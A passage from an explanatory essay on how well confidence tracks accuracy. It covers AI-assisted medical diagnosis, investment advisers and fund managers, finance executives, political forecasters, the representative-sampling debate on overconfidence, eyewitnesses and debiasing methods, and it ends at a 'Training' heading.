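### Diagnosis with AI assistance

An AI system can give a doctor an explanation that fits the patient's symptoms but is wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made students less accurate, while the correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

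In EndoAI (2026), both correct and misleading explanations made the students more confident. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.90 with correct explanations, 1.92 with misleading ones and 1.42 with none. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so their confidence was little help in finding their mistakes.

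With 111 students in three groups, the trial could have missed a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. The participants were also beginners, with little knowledge to help them challenge a plausible explanation. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, tested clinicians, some of them experienced, who were diagnosing autism in children. They were right 62.5% of the time when the AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their average confidence was 1.33 with the system and 1.09 without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .058). Their confidence did not clearly depend on whether the system was right or wrong.

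Doctors' confidence can still reflect their accuracy when they use AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied examiners looking for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When wrong advice from the AI led examiners to abandon a correct decision, they tended to be less confident than usual. Having a colleague review the low-confidence cases would have caught some of these errors.

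## Investors, economists and political forecasters

An investment adviser gets more exact feedback than most doctors, because every year ends with a figure for how much the adviser's clients gained or lost. But that figure reflects both judgment and luck, and one year's result can't show how much each contributed. Kahneman once tried to separate the two by comparing advisers' results across several years.

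### Twenty-five wealth advisers

Before speaking at a firm that managed money for very wealthy clients, Kahneman asked it for data and received the results of about 25 anonymous advisers over eight years. The firm based the advisers' bonuses mainly on these results. Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged .01.

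He was testing for persistence. If some people are better than others at a task, the same people should keep finishing near the top, as the best golfers do. If they differ only in luck, one year's ranking won't help predict the next. Suppose an adviser's result each year is the sum of a lasting ability and that year's luck. Then the correlation between any two years is the share of the variation in annual results that comes from ability, which here would be 1%.

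The evening before his talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with some of the firm's top executives and asked them to guess the correlation. The executives smiled and said things like "not very high", but none of them expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler told them that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. Nobody disputed this or seemed troubled by it. The advisers reacted just as calmly the next morning. An executive who drove Kahneman to the airport said, a little defensively, that he had done very well for the firm and nobody could take that away from him. Kahneman was sure that the firm carried on as before, but he doesn't describe going back to check.

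With only 25 advisers, a single correlation has a standard error of about .20, so two unrelated rankings can easily show a correlation of .20 or −.20. Averaging 28 correlations reduces the standard error to about .04 if the advisers do not differ in skill, so luck alone could easily produce an average of .01. But the result doesn't quite rule out small differences in skill. If the true correlation were .10, Kahneman would still have found an average of .01 or lower about one time in twenty. Differences in skill would then account for 10% of the variation in annual results, but 47% of the variation in eight-year averages, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over time. Even then, a firm that paid bonuses for a single year's results would mostly be rewarding luck.

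The correlation would also have been about zero if all 25 advisers had been equally good, because their rankings would still have changed at random, so it doesn't show that they were useless. To find out whether they added anything, Kahneman would have needed to compare their clients' returns with what the same clients could have earned without them, and he reports no such comparison. He never published the data, so nobody can check whether the results allowed for risk, or whether the worst advisers had left before completing eight years. The story is good evidence of the illusion of skill, in that people can be told their success is mostly luck and carry on as before. It doesn't show how sure the advisers were about any particular investment.

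### Investors who switch stocks

The buyer of a stock thinks its price is too low and the seller thinks it is too high, though they have often seen the same news. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* explains that neither has much reason for confidence, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict how well the stock would do.

Terry Odean, a former student of Kahneman's, tested particular judgments of this kind by searching seven years of records from 10,000 brokerage accounts for every case in which someone sold one stock and soon bought another. These investors presumably expected the new stock to do better. Over the following year, the stocks they sold did better than the ones they bought by an average of 3.3 percentage points, before trading costs.

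Some of these investors may have switched for other reasons, such as reducing their risk. But Odean and his colleague Brad Barber also found that the people who traded most had the worst results. Someone picking stocks at random would pay the same trading costs but wouldn't systematically choose the worse stock. Kahneman argues that individuals do so because they tend to sell stocks that have recently risen, which often keep doing well in the short run, and to buy whatever is in the news.

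### Fund managers

We have much better records on professional fund managers than on Kahneman's advisers. An active fund pools savers' money and pays a manager to choose investments, while an index fund holds all the stocks in some market. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied data from 1984 to 2006 on 3,156 active American funds.

All investors together own the whole market, so active investors can beat it only at one another's expense, and after costs they must trail it on average. Active funds are only some of these investors, so as a group they could still have beaten the market. But the money in them roughly matched the market before fees and earned about 1% a year less after fees.

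With thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by luck. To estimate how many, Fama and French calculated how far each fund had beaten or fallen short of a benchmark with similar holdings, and subtracted this from its monthly returns. The adjusted returns represented an industry in which every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. They then drew months at random from these returns to create 10,000 simulated histories, and compared the spread of results with that of the funds' actual results.

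After fees, the real funds did worse than the imaginary ones at almost every point in the ranking. Only the top 2% or so did about as well. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

Before fees, however, the best funds did better than luck alone would predict and the worst did worse, which suggests that managers differ in ability. Fama and French estimated that funds' true advantage before fees averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, fewer than one fund in six would have a true advantage of more than 1.25 points.

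Differences of this size are hard to detect by testing for persistence. Suppose skill varies across funds with a standard deviation of 1.25 points a year, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between funds' returns in one year and the next would be 1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 6²), or about .04. Kahneman would probably have missed a correlation that small among his 25 advisers. A manager with a true advantage of 1.25 points a year would need about 92 years for his average result to reach two standard errors above zero.

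The simulation may also have missed some skill. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) found that Fama and French's random draws left some young funds with very few months of data. Short records produce extreme results by chance, so the simulation contained too many funds that looked outstanding, which made truly skilled managers harder to recognise. A rival method from 2006 had found many more skilled managers, but Harvey and Liu showed that it often found skill where there was none. When they corrected Fama and French's method, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier results.

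### The latest persistence figures

*U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed American funds to the end of 2025. If only luck mattered, a fund in the top half one year would have a 25% chance of staying there throughout the next two years, and a 6.25% chance throughout the next four.

| Type of fund | Top half in 2023, stayed there through 2025 (luck: 25%) | Top half in 2021, stayed there through 2025 (luck: 6.25%) |
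|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| Medium-sized companies | 32.3% | 8.2% |
| Small companies | 32.9% | 9.8% |
| Companies of all sizes | 43.9% | 6.6% |

Ganti and colleagues take the 4.5% figure as evidence that success usually comes from luck. But that is 15 funds out of 334. Luck would have produced about 21, and a gap of six could easily be chance. The other three types of fund did slightly better than luck over the same period, and all four did better than luck over three years.

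The three-year figures are not good evidence of skill either, because funds that hold similar stocks rise and fall together. Rankings can even reverse. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to the end of 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three years. Only 6% of those that had been in the top quarter stayed there. This is probably because the kinds of stocks the funds owned went in or out of favour, rather than because the managers' skill changed.

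Ganti and colleagues also compared two consecutive five-year periods and found that far fewer than half of the winners repeated their success, but they counted funds that had closed, merged or changed style as failing to repeat. Without those funds, 53% of the winning large-company funds won again, about the share expected by luck. Ganti and colleagues work for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which has a financial interest in the result because it makes money from indexes that compete with active managers.

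### Skill that investors never receive

A fund's returns might fail to persist even if its manager is very good. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) gives the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, Lynch managed an average of about $40 million and beat the benchmark by 2% a month before fees. In his last five years, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion. His advantage in dollars had therefore grown from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, though someone who looked only at the percentages might conclude that his early luck had run out.

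Berk and van Binsbergen argue that money flows to good managers until their advantage is used up. A manager with a few good ideas can invest a small sum in the best of them, but a larger sum forces him to buy stocks he likes less, or to push up the prices of those he likes most. They express this as

advantage = a − b × amount invested

where a is the manager's advantage on the first dollar and b is how quickly it shrinks. His total profit over the benchmark is the amount invested times the advantage. This is greatest when he actively invests a ÷ 2b, and it then equals a² ÷ 4b. If savers give him more than that, he can put the rest in an index.

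Suppose two managers each charge a 1% annual fee and lose 1 percentage point of advantage for every $1 billion they actively invest.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on the first dollar | 3% | 6% |
| Best amount to invest actively | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Advantage on that amount | 1.5% | 3% |
| Yearly profit over the benchmark | $22.5 million | $90 million |
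| Fund size at which fees equal that profit | $2.25 billion | $9 billion |
| Investors' gain over the benchmark, after fees | 0 | 0 |

Savers will keep joining a fund as long as they can gain by it, so both funds should grow until their investors only break even. The second manager then makes four times as much money from the market as the first, but investors in both funds get the same return, so the percentages don't show which manager is better. Managers may therefore be skilled even if their investors' returns show no persistence.

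Berk and van Binsbergen measured fund managers' skill in dollars, multiplying each fund's size by the margin by which its return before fees beat its benchmark. In data on nearly 6,000 funds from 1977 to 2011, the average fund made about $3.2 million a year more than its benchmark. Funds that had done well by this measure tended to keep doing well for up to ten years, but investors' returns after fees showed very little persistence. The fees a fund collected predicted its future dollar gains better than its past gains did, which suggests that investors could recognise good managers.

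Fama and French had already rejected the theory behind this, which Berk and Richard Green published in 2004. It predicts that investors will break even after fees, but Fama and French found that they earned less than the benchmarks. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that those benchmarks ignored trading costs and included strategies that ordinary investors couldn't buy at the time. When they instead compared active funds with index funds that the investment company Vanguard was selling at the time, average returns after fees were not significantly different. They add that active funds as a group can beat the market if other active investors lose, as the amateurs in Odean's study did.

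In their benchmark, Berk and van Binsbergen also gave active funds credit for the convenience of holding many stocks at once, which any index fund provides. This credit accounted for about half of the average gain, but when they removed it, the differences between funds persisted.

Even on this more favourable account, only 43% of funds made money compared with the benchmark, and the median fund lost about $20,000 a month. The average was positive because the better managers controlled most of the money. So some managers are right to believe in their skill, but a client who expects to profit from it after fees is usually mistaken. It's unclear how far the argument applies to Kahneman's advisers, because he doesn't say how much money each managed or whether successful advisers attracted more.

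### Finance chiefs and economists

Fund returns don't show how sure managers are of their judgments, so researchers who want to measure confidence need people to state probabilities. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* uses more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns, collected from senior finance executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the return, but the return fell within the range only 36% of the time.

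McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs* reports that these ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual market returns covered 42.2 points. The 14.5 points appears to be the total width of the range, although the textbook describes it as the distance on either side of the forecast. If returns follow a bell curve, a correctly centred range of that total width would contain them about 34% of the time, close to the 36% observed, while a range twice as wide would contain them about 62% of the time.

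The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Executives who answer at the same time are all predicting the same market return, and ten years contain only ten separate annual returns. One crash can make thousands of forecasts wrong at once, and the study period included the financial crisis. However, the executives' ranges were also too narrow in calmer years. They could have avoided most of the problem by looking up how much the market had varied in the past.

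When markets were especially uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their ranges were least adequate at those times. Executives who were too sure about the market also tended to be too sure about their own companies. CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated* reports that their ranges for their own firms' projects were also unrealistically narrow. This makes it less likely that their market ranges were narrow only because they were careless about something they had no need to predict.

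Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, so the executives' main problem was excessive certainty. When the market return fell outside their predicted range, executives made their next range considerably wider, though usually still too narrow. Unlike the officer assessors Kahneman remembered, these executives learned from their mistakes. The study is only indirect evidence for the illusion of validity, because it doesn't show that the executives' certainty came from a story that fitted the evidence well.

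Many economists forecast the economy as part of their job, and they are overprecise too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to divide 100% among several possible ranges for figures such as growth and inflation. In 2024 Sandy Campbell and Don Moore reported that the economists were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but right only 23% of the time. The economists are also forecasting the same events, so one unexpected recession makes nearly all of them wrong.

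An economist who says she is 53% confident in her forecast is more than twice as confident as her colleagues' record justifies, even though admitting that much doubt may make her seem modest.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of political forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment*, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had given him about 82,000 probability estimates. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

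According to widely quoted figures from the study, about 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. A government that takes an expert's "impossible" literally will not prepare for an event that has roughly a one in seven chance of happening.

The difficulty of predicting politics does not excuse the experts' poor calibration. Like rain forecaster A, someone who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated, for example by giving each of three equally common outcomes a probability of one third. On average, the experts' forecasts were only about as accurate as those equal probabilities.

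But these figures also show that the experts had some ability to predict events. If the three futures are equally common, an event picked at random has a 33% chance of happening. Events the experts called impossible happened at less than half that rate, and events they called certain happened at more than twice that rate. Like rain forecaster B, the experts had useful information but were too confident in it.

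Some experts did much better than others. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events with one big idea, such as the power of free markets, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. How experts thought mattered more than whether they were on the left or the right. Hedgehogs did especially badly at long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

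We would expect this if coherence produces confidence. A hedgehog who knows a lot about a country can fit almost every fact into his theory, and each one makes him more confident. A fox with the same knowledge notices that some of it is evidence against his conclusion. However, Tetlock didn't assign people to think like foxes or hedgehogs, so other differences between the two groups may partly explain the result.

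Tetlock compared the average expert to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and later complained that people had taken the joke to mean that experts know nothing. The average hid the difference between the foxes and the hedgehogs. The experts did better than chance on questions about the following year, and their accuracy fell to about chance only for forecasts three to five years ahead. They easily beat a group of students who had read short summaries of the facts. But specialists were no better than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules that projected past trends forward did better than even the foxes.

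*Conditions for intuitive expertise* takes a bleaker view of the same study. Kahneman and Klein note that the experts did no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and call the task "simply impossible". They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

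Their argument explains why accuracy fell as the experts looked further ahead. It also explains part of the foxes' advantage, since more cautious forecasts score better when nobody can predict the outcome. But caution alone cannot make someone better at telling which events are more likely, and the foxes were better at that too. So at least some of the questions must have had partly predictable answers that the hedgehogs missed.

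## When confidence does track accuracy

Tetlock chose the questions he asked his experts, as researchers do in most experiments on confidence. In the early 1990s, several psychologists argued that this choice, together with random error in people's answers, had produced much of the overconfidence reported in the literature. If they were right, people's confidence is a better guide to their accuracy than it seems.

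### German cities

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposes that people who don't know the answer to a question look for a clue. Someone who has to say which of two West German cities is larger might know that only one of them has a football team in the top league. In the 1988/89 season, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. A person who has picked up this pattern will choose the city with the team, feel about 91% sure, and be right about 91% of the time.

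Someone judging which of two cities is farther north will do worse if the pairs are chosen to be surprising. Quiz writers like to ask about New York and Rome, because almost everyone gets it wrong, and they leave out easy pairs such as Berlin and Rome. Her confidence may be right for typical pairs of cities, but it is too high for a quiz with so many surprising ones.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

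| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Correct when "100%" sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by researchers | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points | 72.4% |
| Cities, drawn at random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points | 90.8% |

Overconfidence disappeared for the cities. Warning half of the students about overconfidence made no difference, and neither did the warning combined with a prize. The prize on its own made students slightly more confident but no more accurate.

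A second experiment tested 97 students on a new random sample of cities. Overconfidence about the cities was 1.8 points among students who stated their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, and 3.7 points among those whose scale started at 0%. The second figure is three times its standard error, so some overconfidence probably remained, though far less than the 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions.

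After every 50 questions in the first experiment, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On general knowledge, the kind of quiz they were used to, they guessed about 25 on average and got 26 right. On the cities, the fair set, they guessed about 27 and got 36 right. They made nearly the same guess for both sets, as if they were estimating how people usually do on quizzes. This casts doubt on the idea that people who are too sure of single answers still know how well they do overall.

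### Random error in stated confidence

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that people who feel equally sure on two occasions don't always state the same probability, and that this inconsistency can look like overconfidence.

Suppose every answer a judge gives has a 70% chance of being right, but she randomly states 90% confidence in half of them and 50% in the other half. A researcher who looks at her 90% answers will find that 70% are right and call her overconfident by 20 points. Her 50% answers are also right 70% of the time, so she is underconfident on those by 20 points. Her average confidence is 70%, which matches her accuracy. Random error of this kind can't explain the overconfidence of rain forecaster B, whose average was too high.

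Real judges know more than this one, but error still makes them look too extreme. Suppose a judge's beliefs are accurate and vary around an average of 75%, and she adds a random error whenever she states one. Then, ignoring the ends of the scale,

accuracy at a stated level = 75% + (stated level − 75%) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of her real beliefs and E is the variance of the errors. This is the familiar rule for regressive prediction. If V and E are equal, she will be right 85% of the time when she says 95%, and 65% of the time when she says 55%. The Konstanz students showed this pattern on the city questions. They were overconfident at the top of the scale, underconfident at the bottom and accurate on average.

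Erev and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and found that grouping the answers by stated probability made people look overconfident, while grouping the same answers by the objective probability of the event made them look too cautious.

Random error in confidence ratings also tends to produce overconfidence on hard quizzes and underconfidence on easy ones, even among people with no bias. If the scale starts at 50%, someone who is guessing between two answers should say 50% and can only err upward, while someone who knows every answer should say 100% and can only err downward.

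The error still does harm, because a client who acts on the first judge's "90%" will be wrong three times in ten, whatever produced the number. The judge's Brier score is 0.25, when she could have had 0.21 by saying 70% every time. But she needs a different remedy from B. If she takes 20 points off every estimate, she will say 70% and 30%, and her average will be 20 points too low. Making each judgment several times and taking the average would help her more.

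### American states

Griffin and Tversky answered the argument about fair sampling in their 1992 paper on the strength and weight of evidence. The Konstanz students had got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, so the city questions might have been too easy to produce overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to address this by selecting 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the students were just as overconfident about those. But these pairs were no longer a random sample, so the result fits both explanations.

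Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. People were right about population 68% of the time, and about turnout and education roughly half the time, no better than guessing. Their average confidence was about 75% for population, 60% for turnout and 66% for education. They were overconfident on all three, even though nobody had picked the pairs to mislead them.

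People in the study were equally inaccurate about states' voter turnout and graduation rates, but they were more confident about graduation rates. Most Americans have some impression of which states are well educated, perhaps from their famous universities, but few have any impression of which states vote most. The impression of education made people more confident without making them more accurate. This is close to the illusion of validity, and it occurred in a fair sample.

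Gigerenzer and colleagues had also objected that, on one view of probability, the term applies only to long runs of events, so someone's confidence in a single answer can't meaningfully be compared with a frequency. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that this would excuse clear mistakes. They argued that even if we can't attach an exact probability to one person's death, we can say that he is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that anyone who judges otherwise is wrong. They also repeated the argument that the city questions had been too easy.

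The philosophical objection matters less when a person knows how others will use her probability estimates. In the second Konstanz experiment, researchers told students, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers they called X% likely should be correct. The students were as overconfident about the general-knowledge questions as before.

### What remains of the overconfidence

By 1998 there were enough studies to compare representative and unrepresentative samples of questions directly. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) collected 130 sets of results on two-choice general-knowledge questions. It counted a sample as representative only if the study reported drawing it at random from a defined population.

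| | Selected questions (95 samples) | Randomly drawn questions (35 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard samples, matched at 65% accuracy | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident about both kinds of sample, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would predict, and only their accuracy differed. The last row is a partial answer to Griffin and Tversky's objection. Among equally hard samples, the random ones produced half as much overconfidence, so difficulty can't explain the whole difference. But five points of overconfidence is still more than chance would produce.

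Juslin and colleagues argued that most of the remaining link between difficulty and overconfidence is also an artefact. It comes partly from errors at the ends of the scale and partly from using the same accuracy scores to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose people are 75% confident on two equally hard quizzes and would score 75% on both in the long run, but by luck they score 70% on one and 80% on the other. The first quiz then looks harder and people look overconfident on it by five points, while the second looks easier and they look underconfident by five. To avoid this, Juslin and colleagues split each of their own laboratory's 17 random samples in two, and used one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence.

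With both corrections, the link between difficulty and overconfidence shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated overconfidence was then about 3 points on questions that people get right half the time, and almost zero at 65% accuracy. Juslin and colleagues warned that each correction rests on assumptions and that mistakes could accumulate when the two are combined. They also found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

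The critics were largely right about two-choice trivia questions. A quiz full of questions with surprising answers can't show that people are generally overconfident. Some topics still mislead people when the questions are sampled fairly, as education levels misled Griffin and Tversky's participants. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues removed the statistical effects and likewise found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, but real differences between topics. They also found pronounced overconfidence when people gave ranges for a quantity. The finance chiefs showed this kind of overconfidence, called overprecision, in their market forecasts.

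The review covered only facts with which people had no extensive professional experience, so it doesn't show that doctors or economists are well calibrated. It does weaken the evidence from the experiment in which internists were far too confident about two difficult cases, because the researchers had chosen those cases for their difficulty. It barely affects the evidence from the Israeli officer board, because the officers predicted grades for the candidates they had accepted, who hadn't been chosen for being hard to judge.

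The artefact debate also leaves open where confidence comes from. Gigerenzer and colleagues assumed that people under time pressure stop at the first clue that distinguishes the two answers and base their confidence on that clue alone. If so, a second clue that agrees with the first should not make them more confident. But in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with aptitude tests, people were more confident when two overlapping tests agreed, and Koriat found evidence that confidence rises with agreement among the considerations that come to mind. The theory may describe quick answers to quiz questions better than considered predictions about a person.

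Unfair samples also occur outside laboratories. A specialist sees the patients whom other doctors couldn't diagnose, and a court mostly hears disputes that neither side thought hopeless. If a specialist's confidence matches her accuracy on ordinary patients, she will be overconfident about the ones other doctors send her, for the same reason that a student is overconfident about New York and Rome. Her overconfidence can still harm those patients, even though the selection explains it.

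### Weather forecasters

The rain forecasts that Brier tabulated in 1950 were badly calibrated, but forecasters later improved. The US Weather Bureau began publishing percentage chances of rain nationwide in 1965, which gave forecasters years of practice. When Murphy and his colleague Robert Winkler studied thousands of rain forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s, they found that the stated chances closely matched how often it rained. The forecasters also used most of the percentage scale, so people could tell from the forecasts which days were likely to be wet.

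A rain forecaster makes the same kind of numerical prediction every day and usually learns within a day whether it rained, so she can't explain away her errors. Because she has to forecast every day, her record isn't a selection of unusual storms. Her skill may not extend to rarer events, however. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* cites research showing that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail.

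### Eyewitnesses

In 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells, who had long taken different views of the evidence, jointly concluded that an eyewitness's confidence is a useful guide to accuracy at the first identification, provided that the police conduct it fairly. Psychologists had told courts for decades that confidence was a poor guide. A fair line-up has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the other people, whom the police know to be innocent. The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect, tells the witness that the culprit may not be there, and records how sure the witness is immediately after the identification.

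In experiments that met these conditions, witnesses who identified a suspect with high confidence were right roughly 95% of the time, while those with low confidence were wrong much more often. Confidence tracked accuracy far more closely than it did among clinicians, where the correlation was .15, although the two figures measure different things.

The 95% depends on how often the police suspect is the culprit. Suppose witnesses confidently identify the culprit in 30 of every 100 line-ups that include him, and confidently identify an innocent suspect in 1 of every 100 that don't. If half of all line-ups include the culprit, 97% of confident identifications are correct. If the police hold line-ups on weak evidence and only a fifth include him, the figure falls to 88%. The drop comes entirely from the lower base rate, since the witnesses' memory and confidence are the same in both cases.

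A witness's confidence in court is less informative than her confidence at the line-up. Between the line-up and the trial, an officer may have told her that she picked the right man, and she will have seen his face again and repeated her story. In 2011 the lawyer Brandon Garrett published a study of the trials of people later cleared by DNA evidence. In 161 cases of mistaken identification, 57% of the records showed that the witness had not been certain at first, but almost all of these witnesses were certain by the time of the trial. Like Oskamp's judges, they grew more confident without becoming more accurate, but in these cases someone could have recorded their initial confidence.

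Other researchers have questioned how far courts can rely on these results, because police often fail to meet one or more of the conditions. A witness who had a poor view of the culprit may also be sure of the wrong person from the start. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, since in real cases researchers seldom know who committed the crime.

### Forecasting tournaments

Political forecasters in recent tournaments have done much better than most of Tetlock's original experts. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency funded a competition in which teams of researchers recruited volunteers to predict world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. In 2017, Don Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the team's forecasts, in which thousands of people made predictions about hundreds of events.

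The forecasters in this tournament were overconfident by about three percentage points overall, and most overconfident in the forecasts they were surest of. A reader should therefore have discounted a near-certain prediction more than one of 70%. Even so, the forecasters' confidence distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

Some of these forecasters were consistently better than others. Each year the organisers named roughly the top 2% superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported a correlation of about .65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next, and found that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status each year. Among Kahneman's wealth advisers the equivalent correlation was .01. Some of the forecasters' consistency came from teamwork rather than individual talent, because the organisers put superforecasters in teams together,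 and working in a good team improves people's forecasts.

Several differences could explain why these forecasters did better than Tetlock's earlier experts. Most of their questions were about the next few months, while many of the earlier ones were about events years away. The forecasters could also revise their forecasts as news came in. And they had volunteered to be scored, which probably deterred people who mainly wanted to defend a theory. The tournament therefore gives good reason to take a forecaster's confidence seriously on a precise question about the next few months, but much less reason to do so on questions that will take decades to resolve.

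### Predictable environments and practice

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be predictable enough to provide valid cues, which are things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens afterwards. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Klein had formed his view of intuition by studying firefighting commanders. They usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire from patterns learned over more than ten years, imagined how the obvious plan would work out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. A burning building shows signs of danger before it collapses, so a commander can learn to sense the danger even if he can't say what he noticed. His experience would help him less in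 a burning skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, because he would have had no chance to learn about such fires.

A predictable environment can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein give poker as an example, because a good player can learn which bets are favourable even though many of them lose. They also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed occupations in which researchers had found real expertise and others in which experienced people performed poorly. The first list included test pilots, chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges, and the second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians appeared on both because they are skilled at some tasks but not others.

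People can't tell from how certain they feel whether the conditions hold. Wrong answers come to mind in the same way as right ones, and Kahneman and Klein say that "no subjective marker" distinguishes them. When they ask people to guess the final college grades of Julie, who could read fluently at four, most people immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading. This guess comes to mind as easily as a nurse's recognition that a baby is ill. Only facts about the setting, such as how weakly early reading predicts grades and how often the judge has learned the outcome of similar guesses, show that the nurse's judgment deserves trust and the guess about Julie doesn't.

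Experts sometimes know when they are out of their depth. A good doctor may notice that a patient's symptoms fit no disease she knows, and start a careful search for the cause. Kahneman and Klein distinguish noticing something odd about a patient from noticing something odd about one's own reasoning, which they think people are much worse at. They also observe that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have direct consequences.

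The accuracy of confident eyewitnesses fits this conclusion. A witness has a lifetime of practice at recognising faces, and a face usually looks much the same a week later. Her confidence is informative for these reasons and because the line-up is fair. She would feel just as sure if an officer had pointed out the suspect beforehand, so a jury has to ask how the police ran the identification before giving her confidence any weight.

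### Listing reasons against an answer

One of the easiest ways to bring confidence closer to accuracy can be to make people look for evidence against their own answer, which Koriat and colleagues tested in 1980. In their first experiment, 73 people answered ten two-choice questions in the normal way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against both options, which took about three minutes per question. Overconfidence fell markedly, and what remained was mostly in answers that people thought at least 90% likely to be right.

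The second experiment showed which reasons mattered. In it, 200 people each answered 30 questions normally, then another 30 after writing one reason for their answer, one reason against it, or one of each.

- Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one.
- Writing a reason against it significantly improved calibration.
- Writing one of each helped only slightly, and the improvement could have been chance. People in this group often wrote a reason against that merely qualified the reason for.

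The effect was modest. For all three groups combined, the calibration error in Murphy's split of the Brier score fell from about .015 to .011. The square roots of these figures give the typical gap between stated probability and accuracy, which fell from about 12 percentage points to between 10 and 11. The improvement must have been larger in the group that wrote only reasons against, since the other groups changed little. People also found writing only reasons against hard, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in this group because they wrote mostly reasons in favour.

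Even people who had written down reasons against an answer took little account of them when deciding how confident to be. In the first experiment, their confidence correlated .56 with the total strength of the reasons for the option they chose, but only .03 with the strength of the reasons for the other option and .00 with the strength of the reasons against their own. Koriat and colleagues suggested that writing down reasons makes people less confident in general, but that they still rely on the supporting reasons when they compare one answer with another. If so, the exercise improves calibration much more than discrimination.

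Klein's "premortem" applies a similar idea to plans. Team members imagine that their project has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Each person then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when they take failure as a fact, and because organisations tend to silence doubters after committing to a plan. They don't say how much it improves calibration.

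### Training

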